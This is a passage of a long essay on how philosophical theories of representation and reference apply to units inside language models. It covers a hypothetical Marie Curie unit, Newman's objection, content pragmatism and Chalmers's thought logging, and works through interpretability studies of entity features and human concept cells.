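We could try to use Marie's second Nobel Prize to settle whether A represents Marie or Pierre. Suppose a fifth unit, E, is connected to A but not to B. If E represents the second prize, A represents Marie. But E might represent the street accident that killed Pierre, and then A represents Pierre. We can't determine which is right from the structure alone.

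A large model connects someone as famous as Marie Curie with thousands of other things, so another person is unlikely to fit the whole pattern equally well. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If unit A fits Curie in a thousand relations but leads to "Paris" as a birthplace, we can say that A represents her with the wrong birthplace. Two people are more likely to fit equally well if the training text contains little about them, as with two witnesses who appear only in one joint statement.

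### Newman's objection and the reply from use

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any relation counts, any collection of things has every structure that its size allows. For example, we can assign four units to the four Curies at random, and then count two units as related exactly when their assigned people are married to each other. This relation mirrors marriage perfectly, but we could define one that does the same for four asteroids in place of the units. From the mere existence of a structural correspondence, then, we learn only that there are enough units.

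The usual reply is that the system must also use the structure. Williams divides this requirement into two, drawing on Shea. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relation between the states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the world, but no process in the brain responds to the shades. The second, success relevance, requires the system's success to depend on how well its internal structure matches the outside one. Distances in a frog's activation space might match distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

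Language models show some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to its activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and Williams treats the result as suggestive.

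Success relevance is harder to show because words also have a structure. Writers tend to mention "France" and "Paris" together, so word statistics partly match the geography. A model could succeed by matching those statistics alone, and its match with geography would then be a side effect. This is a structural version of the distality problem. It also applies to the Curies, whose names are related in text much as the people were in life.

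Williams proposes an experiment that uses cases where real-world relations differ from word statistics. For example, texts probably pair "Australia" with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to match the real capitals more closely, or separately to match the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's output more. What counts as an improvement depends on whether training rewarded likely text or accurate answers.

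Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment. They used a probe to find how two models encoded the coordinates of cities, then moved the activations away from the values that the probe associated with the true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country in which each city lies. Moving the activations closer to those values helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use the encoding, but they didn't test whether the encoding's match with word statistics explains the results better. They also scored the models on true answers, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

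### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text. It proposes that this happens because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. To compare representations, researchers give a vision model pictures and a language model their captions, then check whether pictures that the vision model represents similarly have captions that the language model represents similarly.

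Landau and Keren object that this kind of agreement can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose both models treat a cow at night as they treat a horse. Their agreement doesn't show whether both are mistaken or both represent "horse, or cow at night". Landau and Keren think the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To learn what these structures represent, they recommend studying what the structures do in particular tasks.

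Some of the measured agreement is also due to chance, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Measures of overall similarity give positive scores even to unrelated activations, and these scores rise as layers get wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they offer more comparisons. Landau and Keren describe this finding as a growth in spurious correlations between activations and properties, but its proofs are about scores that compare two models.

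Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. They repeat this many times and set a threshold *τ* that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. If the original score is *s* and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

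Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. It reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

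With only 1,024 items, however, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% in a collection of that size to 0.8% among 15 million items. In a large collection, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with another of the same make. The paper concludes that such models share broad categories but not finer distinctions. This weakens any argument that uses convergence to support a label for an individual, since two models could agree about scientists in general without agreeing on what separates Marie Curie from Rosalind Franklin.

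In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both results. As a collection grows, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so at least part of the fall is due to a finer comparison. They also found that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity because researchers apply it to the best match across all layers. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected scores still rose with model size in all four families of language models they tested. So whether models converge in their overall structure remains open. But even perfect agreement wouldn't determine the labels, because if two models both contained the pattern of the Curie family, A and B would be interchangeable in both.

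### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan denies that any special relation holds between a state and what it represents. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she explains that she is a realist about vehicles, the states that carry content, but she thinks researchers attribute contents to them for practical reasons. Commenting on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she points out that the relations theorists propose between a mental state and cows also hold between that state and undetached cow parts. She argues that no such relation is precise enough to determine one content.

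Egan's precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* illustrates her alternative with early vision. Part of the visual system calculates how quickly light intensity changes across an image. In an animal's normal surroundings, sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects. According to Egan, the calculation and this fact about the surroundings are enough to explain how the animal finds edges. Saying that a state "represents an edge" adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the animal's ability to find edges. The gloss also lets us call the state mistaken when something other than an edge causes it, but the state is accurate or mistaken only relative to the gloss.

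On this view, Millikan and Neander don't have to disagree about the frog. Egan says a researcher can interpret the frog's state as "fly" to explain its place in its environment, as "food" to explain how it survives, or as "small, dark, moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works.

Rosa Cao takes a similarly pragmatic view of brains and neural networks. She counts something as a representation if researchers can reliably identify it, for example with a probe, and if manipulating it has the effects that its supposed role predicts. A state may therefore count as a representation relative to one probe and purpose but not another. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), Cao said that neuroscientists can keep using "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as they don't use the ambiguity to suggest they have explained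 something they haven't.

Critics doubt that this position is stable. A commenter on Egan's precis objected that a researcher who calls something a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted it, so she can't describe it neutrally first and add the content later. Egan replied that the ability being explained may involve content even if the explanation doesn't. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that the view, when pressed, risks turning into one of its rivals, such as the view that content is a natural relation or that there is no content. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues that content does explain things in some areas of neuroscience, so content can't always be a gloss.

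### Which label predicts better?

If content is only the observer's description of a unit, no further fact makes "Marie Curie" the correct label and "the string Curie" the wrong one. But an engineer can still suppress the unit and check whether answers about the Curie temperature of iron get worse. The two labels lead to different predictions about this, and at most one is right. Pragmatists therefore replace the question of what the unit really represents with the testable question of which label gives better predictions.

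The best way to describe a unit depends on what researchers want to predict. A complete list of the text patterns that activate it would be the most accurate description, but researchers have only a partial list, taken from passages they have already seen. The label "Marie Curie" is shorter and lets them predict new cases, such as the unit's response to a description of her in another language. It also lets them predict that strengthening the unit will make the model more likely to mention Warsaw, which they couldn't predict from a list of inputs.

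Some pairs of labels for a unit, such as "Marie Curie" and "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes", almost always lead to the same predictions. A pragmatist can treat such labels as equally good, while a realist will say that one may still be wrong. An engineer can ignore this disagreement until the model receives an input for which the labels lead to different predictions, but nobody can list all such inputs in advance.

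Claims about error are harder for pragmatism to explain. If a unit is mistaken only relative to a gloss, two researchers with different purposes could disagree about whether the model has confused Pierre with Marie, and both be right. They could still agree on the results of Harding's correct intervention, such as the model's answer changing from "Warsaw" to "Paris".

### Chalmers's propositional interpretability

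Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability research should identify the propositions a model represents as well as its concepts. A model with active units for "kill" and "humans" might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to a proposition, because believing that a war has started is different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record a model's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence over time. One entry might read "Judgement, confidence 0.9: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw".

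The entry is correct only if the log has the right content for each part. If the unit labelled "Marie Curie" really represents "Marie or Pierre", the log attributes the wrong judgement to the model. To write a thought log, we therefore need a theory of content that we can use to determine what a network represents from facts about its computations and perhaps its surroundings.

Chalmers says that most such theories rely on information, use or both, which are also the basis of Harding's first two criteria. Probing relies mainly on information. Causal tracing, which locates the activations that matter most for producing an answer, relies almost entirely on use. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often doesn't settle which of several contents is correct.

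Combining information with use isn't enough for a log. The theory must also explain how separate concepts combine into a proposition. Feng and colleagues (2024) began to address this with probes that detect names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe that detects which name goes with which country. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The theory must also distinguish goals from beliefs, and Chalmers notes that current probes don't obviously extend to goals.

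Egan could accept a thought log as a set of glosses if it served a stated purpose. Chalmers also finds these descriptions useful and allows for several kinds of explanation. But his project is to find the attitudes that follow from the facts about the system. If each entry depended on the reader's purposes, a safety team and a product team could keep different logs of the same model, and neither would be the "real" one.

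A further difficulty is that content may depend on a system's surroundings. On the most popular theories, a person's thoughts are about water partly because of the liquid around them. Chalmers suggests either giving the logging system facts about the surroundings or recording only "narrow" content, which depends on the internal states of the system being logged and nothing else. A narrow log could list water as "the clear liquid around here" and Marie Curie as "the physicist who discovered polonium", but the second description also fits Pierre Curie, who discovered it with her.

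## Representing one individual

Dennis Stampe, an early causal theorist, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the photograph seems to be of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. Its likeness to Judy can't be the reason, because it looks just as much like Trudy, and a bad photograph of Judy might not look much like either twin.

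A perfect copy of a cup of coffee is also coffee, so a unit for coffee should respond to it. But a perfect copy of Marie Curie would be a different person, even though she would share all of Curie's general properties, such as her looks and her skill in chemistry. A unit that responded only to general properties would therefore represent a type of person, however detailed, rather than Curie herself. A similar problem arises without perfect copies, because real people share names and a short text may contain only facts that are true of several people.

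Any causal link between Marie Curie and the invented unit runs through the people who wrote about her.

### Names as descriptions

Philosophers of language have asked a similar question about what makes a name refer to one person. According to the description theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, speakers connect a name with a description, and the name refers to whoever fits it. Later versions use a cluster of descriptions, most of which the person must fit. On this theory, the unit represents Marie Curie if the information it gives later layers fits her better than it fits anyone else.

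Saul Kripke argued against the theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), partly by considering what might have happened. If Marie Curie had given up research after her first Nobel Prize, Linus Pauling would have been the first person to win two, but she would still have been Marie Curie. Her name and the description "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes" therefore differ in meaning, even though they fit the same person.

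Another of his arguments is about ignorance and error. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a version in which a student, Luke, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano, although the only substantial description he has fits Gödel.

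A defender could suggest the description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this could also be false of him. Contemporaries might have called both men "Georg Kreisel", and the names we know might have come later, but Luke would still be talking about Peano.

### Causal chains

Kripke proposed instead that somebody gives a person a name, others learn it, and they pass it on. The name refers to the person who was originally given it, whatever later speakers believe about them. Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from.

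Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models. If ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the pattern refers to nobody, because it has no history that leads back to Peano. A language model's training text does have such a history. And if Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence, a model doesn't need experience with Peano to refer to him either. Whether it does refer to him depends on whether it belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think there is some reason to say it belongs, since chatbots use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

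Causal chains can also determine which of two identical people a unit represents. Suppose a distant planet has duplicates of Marie Curie and all the books about her. A model trained there in the same way could have the same weights as one trained here. On the causal view, the unit in each model could represent only the woman on its own planet. As with Swampman, the difference would lie only in the models' histories.

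Several philosophers reject the argument about language models. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. The argument draws on work on contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened and not another. The history of "Peano" may explain why the name refers to Peano and not Gödel without explaining why it refers to anyone at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have them, and that deferring to other speakers can't replace them. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require a modest, implicit intention to follow the community's usage, like a child's, but leave open whether models have it.

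Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that intentions are necessary. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" by mistake has still produced the word "bat". They look instead to which entry in the speaker's mental dictionary produced the word, and to where that entry came from. "Racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning sports equipment have separate entries with separate histories. Mandelkern and Linzen say that Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, hold that models don't belong to our speech community but that their words still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible.

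Even if a model's words refer to a person, no unit inside the model has to represent that person. A photocopier can print "Marie Curie", and the words will refer to her, but nothing in the photocopier represents her. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only about words and set aside whether the model itself refers. Stone and Stojnić's account is closer to the question about units because it depends on what happens inside the speaker. By analogy, a unit would represent Marie Curie if the network used it to produce and interpret her name, and if training had shaped it through uses of the name that go back to her. But their account is about words, so "Marie Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska" could have separate entries, whereas a unit for the person should serve both names.

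### Dominant sources and mental files

Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's theory couldn't explain how names change bearers. In one of his examples, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip and call him by that name. At first they say false things about the man who left. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the source of most of what they associate with the name, and eventually "Turnip" refers to him.

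Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. The descriptions therefore help determine what the name refers to, but they don't have to be true. A villager's information might include a false story about Turnip, but it is still about Turnip if he is the source of most of the important information.

François Recanati and others have developed a similar idea using "mental files". A file collects information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. The file is about that thing because of the thinker's relation to it, such as seeing it or hearing about it from others, not because the information fits. A file could be about Marie Curie even if everything in it were false of her.

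Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply both ideas to an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that rates a loan applicant called Lucie. One could read its output as "something with all these properties is high risk", leaving the bank to assume that Lucie is the person with those properties. But some of the data will probably be wrong, so the description may not fit her. Cappelen and Dever suggest treating the data as a file, so that the output is about Lucie if she is the file's dominant source, even when some of the data is wrong.

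This gives the best answer so far to what would make the invented unit represent Marie Curie. The unit's "file" would have to be the set of associations through which it affects later layers, such as its tendency to make "Warsaw", "radium" and "Nobel" more likely. The unit represents her if these associations came mainly from text that derives from her life. "The first person to win two Nobel Prizes" is then one entry among many, so if historians found that somebody else had won two prizes earlier, the entry would be wrong but the unit would still represent her.

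The answer depends on what makes a source dominant. Evans thought some information matters more than other information, so the dominant source need not be the one that supplies the most, but he gave no exact rule. A researcher could count the training passages that derive from Marie and those that derive from Pierre, but many accounts of their joint work derive from both. Cappelen and Dever think dominance depends partly on the interests of the people interpreting the system. They imagine a model that assesses the US economy from national data but gradually comes to rely on the data from California. Whether its output is then about California or the whole country may depend on what its users want to know. On this view, a change in users' interests could change what a unit represents, even if the network stayed the same.

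Aiden Gray, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, objects that calling a mental file "labelled" with a name doesn't explain how the file and the name are connected. Cappelen and Dever agree that the mental file theory relies heavily on metaphor. Researchers would have to find out whether a neural network keeps information about one person together at all.

### Four tests

Researchers can test whether a unit works like a file for a person by giving the model passages that mention the person without the usual name or description, or that apply either one to someone else. The table shows what to expect from a unit that responds to the string "Marie Curie", one that responds to anybody described as the first winner of two Nobel Prizes, and one that works like a file for Curie.

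| Test passage | String | Description | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one name: a dentist in Leeds who is also called Marie Curie | active | inactive | inactive |
| One person, two names: Maria Skłodowska's schooldays, with no mention of prizes | inactive | inactive | active |
| A biography with most facts changed: Marie Curie becomes a sailor and never studies science | active | inactive | active |
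| A fictional person: an invented chemist, Anna Lind, is the first to win two Nobel Prizes | inactive | active | inactive |

The passage about the dentist has to make clear early that she isn't the physicist, because a model that processes text in order can't use information that comes later.

Passing all four tests would rule out the string and this particular description, but not every description. The description "the person most texts call Marie Curie" would produce nearly the same test results as the file. Kripke's arguments, rather than the tests, give reasons to reject that description as the meaning of the name. To show that the file is about Curie, the researcher also needs evidence about where the training text came from.

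### Namesakes and aliases inside language models

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether five models keep mentions of the same thing together and mentions of different things apart. They used sentences in which each name is labeled with what it refers to. They gave each sentence to the model twice in a row and recorded the activations at the last token of the name in the second copy, so that the model had already processed the whole sentence.

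For each person, place or organisation, the researchers averaged the activations from its mentions and checked which mentions lay close to that average. They measured what share of the nearby mentions referred to the right thing, which is like precision, and what share of its mentions were nearby, which is like recall. They combined the two into an F1 score and plotted it against how ambiguous or varied the names were. The area under this curve, which would be 1 for a perfect score, was 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for things with several names, although the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

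In Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the start of the network to 0.87 at layer 8, mostly because of context. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first but clearly separate by then. The model still had difficulty matching dissimilar names for the same thing, such as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" for a basketball team. Its F1 score in such cases was only 0.5.

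Random numbers scored almost perfectly in spaces with many dimensions, so Sakata and colleagues first reduced the activations to 20 dimensions, using a method that looks for directions separating the labelled groups. The results therefore show that the activations contain information about identity, but they do not show on their own that the network uses it. Models predicted words better when their activations separated entities more clearly, which is some indirect evidence that they do use it.

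Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied whether models' answers change when a question uses an alias. They took alternative names from Wikipedia, which redirects them to the main article, and wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the name. They tested 13 models on 15,888 pairs. Pythia-12B, an openly available model, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but said that Jack Back, his pseudonym, is an actor. It also named the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro, but answered correctly when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. In a preliminary check on another set of questions, the same model answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs.

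Small changes in spelling caused the fewest inconsistencies, and pseudonyms, alternative names and abbreviations caused the most. Accuracy often depended on how frequently the training text mentioned the person under any name, as well as on the frequency of the particular name used. This suggests that models partly pool what they learn under different names, as a mental file would, because if each name had an entirely separate store of facts, only its own frequency should matter. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell whether a wrong answer about Jack Back means that it has two files for one man or one file that the pseudonym fails to activate.

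The same difficulty arises between languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely recall facts consistently across languages when they represent the people and things involved differently in each language. Prompts designed to make these representations more alike also made the answers more consistent.

A file should also be accessible without any name. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested this in *Before the Word* with descriptions of 200 everyday objects and three small models. After reading a description, each model's activations were more similar to those for the object's name than to those for comparable names. Copying the activations from the whole description into a prompt with an uninformative description also made the right name more likely. But copying a single position halfway through the network had only a weak effect, and another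 method of reading the name from the activations did little better than chance. Cárdenas Piepereit claims only that the activations carry information about the name, not that they have the object as their content. People may also be harder to identify by description than objects, since many more descriptions fit several people.

### People who never existed

The encyclopedia lists empty names among the general objections to causal theories. Santa Claus, for example, doesn't exist, so he can't cause anything. The causal chain behind his name may lead back to a real person, Saint Nicholas, but Kripke pointed out that children who talk about Santa Claus probably aren't referring to the saint. The idea of a dominant source explains this, since the stories about reindeer and chimneys come from writers and illustrators rather than from the saint's life. But a unit for Santa Claus doesn't represent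 those writers and illustrators either.

A description theory handles this more easily. The unit represents a man who brings presents at Christmas, and nobody fits that description. A defender of mental files can say that the file contains information but refers to no one. We can then still describe the unit's role in the network.

A unit for Santa Claus could pass the same tests as one for Marie Curie. It could respond to "Father Christmas" and "Père Noël", stay active in a story where he stops giving presents and opens a bakery, and make the model mention reindeer when a researcher strengthens it. The tests can therefore support the label "Santa Claus" without showing that the unit is connected to a real person. The two units differ in the history of the text the model learned from, and a researcher who didn't already know which person was real couldn't find that difference in the activations.

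### Recognising a name without identifying the person

A model can also contain units that respond to familiar names in general. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such units in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between.

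They then examined SAE features at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They selected the features with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so that a feature for famous basketball players alone wouldn't qualify.

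The best feature for known names was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The best one for unknown names was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The most general features were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these songs.

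The features affected how the models answered. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

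Attention, the mechanism by which a network moves information between positions in a text, partly explains this. Later parts of the model normally retrieve facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend to that position less, even for a known name, and strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. The effects on refusals were weaker in larger models, and the interventions were large, about twice the usual size of the activations.

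A researcher who compares passages about Marie Curie with passages about obscure chemists could mistake a unit that responds to any familiar name for one that represents Curie. Such a unit would separate the two groups perfectly, and only passages about other famous people, such as Albert Einstein, would show that it isn't specific to her.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, the two kinds of unit appear in one circuit. Features associated with being unable to answer become active by default when a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate others associated with known people and known answers. These suppress the features for being unable to answer, and the model outputs "basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the features for being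 unable to answer stay active, and the model outputs an apology for being unable to find him.

When researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made the model sound uncertain. But the circuit is only part of the explanation, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

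The model can make the same mistake without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several features for known people and known answers were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, the features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

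More recent models also treat some unknown names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names as specific people. A model's claim to know someone is therefore weak evidence that it has identified them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter test, an open question about a person that includes their job, employer and field to distinguish, for example, one Wei Zhang from another. The model gets credit only for specific facts that weren't in the question.

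A model can invent a fact about Marie Curie even when its Curie unit represents the right woman. If someone asks what she ate on the morning of her second Nobel ceremony, the familiarity of her name may suppress the model's refusal to answer. The error is then in the model's estimate of how much information it has about her, so changing the Curie unit wouldn't fix it.

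## Cells and neurons that respond to one person

Neuroscientists recorded cells in the human brain that seem to represent one person years before anyone reported such units in artificial networks. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) traces the idea to two neuroscientists who proposed it almost simultaneously in the 1960s. Jerzy Konorski suggested that the brain has "gnostic" cells for complex things, and Jerome Lettvin described a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. In the strictest version of the idea, exactly one cell represents each person, and that cell responds to nobody else.

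### Selectivity and invariance

A unit is selective if it responds to very few of the things researchers test, and invariant if it responds to the same thing in many forms, such as photographs, drawings and a written name. Selectivity roughly corresponds to precision, and invariance to recall.

Selectivity alone doesn't show that a unit encodes a person's identity, and neither does a response to every picture of that person. A unit that responds to one photograph of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and to nothing else in the test, may be responding to her coat. If a unit responds to every picture of her, it may respond to every face. Even a unit that responds to every picture of her and to nothing else in the test could represent a television series she appeared in, or also respond to a friend of hers whom the researchers didn't show.

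### The 2005 recordings

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues studied eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where the seizures began, and fine wires at the tips recorded cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had activated a cell. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

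The researchers recorded 993 units, some of which combined several neurons that the equipment couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, each responding on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one were invariant, 38 of them for a particular person and the rest for buildings, animals or foods. Eight of the 132 responded to pictures of a person and to that person's written name, but to no other name.

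To measure invariance, the researchers scored each unit by the chance that a random picture of the person produces a stronger response than a random picture of anything else. A score of 0.5 means the unit's responses don't distinguish the person's pictures from the others, and a score of 1 means they distinguish them perfectly. They counted a unit as invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures.

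One cell in the hippocampus had a perfect score of 1 for photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own. It fired about five times in response to each of seven such photographs and was almost silent for most of the other 80 pictures. Those other pictures included photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt, which the cell didn't respond to. If the researchers had counted these as pictures of Aniston, the score would have been lower.

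A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. The written name looks nothing like her face, so visual resemblance can't explain why the cell responded to both.

A third unit is a real example of the disjunction problem. It responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India, so its content might have been "opera house or temple". But the patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. This suggests that the patient's brain misrepresented the temple, so the researchers treated all the pictures as showing one landmark.

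Kubska and Kamiński describe a later experiment with a similar result. Researchers found a cell that responded to the actress Whoopi Goldberg but not to the singer Bob Marley, then showed the patient faces that blended the two. The cell responded strongly when the patient recognised Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised Marley. Its activity depended on whom the patient thought the picture showed, as we would expect of a state that can be incorrect.

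### Co-stars and other associates

The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*, even though Aniston wasn't in the picture. Kubska and Kamiński suggest that the cell probably responded to the concept of the series. Arruda and Quian Quiroga disagree in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026), because the cell didn't respond to other cast members. They think the response reflected a link between the two women in the patient's experience.

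A similar case comes from a 2009 study, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, which added names spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* reports that one cell responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Another cell responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the test.

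Reminding is unlikely to be the general explanation for cells that respond to more than one picture. If it were, a cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow might represent only Aniston, and respond to Kudrow because she reminds the patient of Aniston. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of explanation in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, using 261 units that each responded to more than one picture. The units began to respond after an average of 253 milliseconds, compared with 409 in an earlier experiment in which a cue made patients recall a picture. The patients also saw about 100 pictures without being told to connect them. However, an average can't rule out reminding for a single cell.

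Some studies exclude units that respond to more than one picture before the analysis begins. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 339 that responded to at least one picture. They discarded the 25 that responded to more than one. Of the remaining 314, 86 also responded to the written name of what their picture showed, and only these counted as "concept cells". A concept cell therefore responded, by definition, to only one thing in the test.

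The same study also found strong evidence that these cells do more than respond to images. Patients learned a story made from the pictures and then recalled it in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before their own picture appeared, while the patient was recalling that part of the story without seeing an image of it.

### How much the groups of cells overlap

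Rey, Gori and colleagues studied how cells in six patients respond to different pictures of one person in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020). They presented three pictures, the written name and the spoken name 30 times each. Thirty-five of 450 units responded, seven of them to more than one person or thing. The cells mostly responded fully or not at all, and a statistical decoder could identify which picture the patient was seeing from the strength of the response in only seven of the 35.

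Rey and colleagues combined their results with earlier ones to estimate how far the groups of cells for two stimuli overlap. Suppose that a picture of Bill Clinton activates 1,000 cells in somebody's medial temporal lobe. The estimates imply roughly the following:

| Second stimulus | Share of the cells that also respond | Cells out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Another picture of Bill Clinton | about 80% | 800 |
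| His written or spoken name | about 40% | 400 |
| A picture of Hillary Clinton, a close associate | about 4% | 40 |
| A picture of the footballer Lionel Messi, who has no connection with him | under 1% | fewer than 10 |

The figures come from the chance that a cell which responds to one stimulus will also respond to another, averaged over many cells and patients. Nobody has recorded 1,000 such cells in one person.

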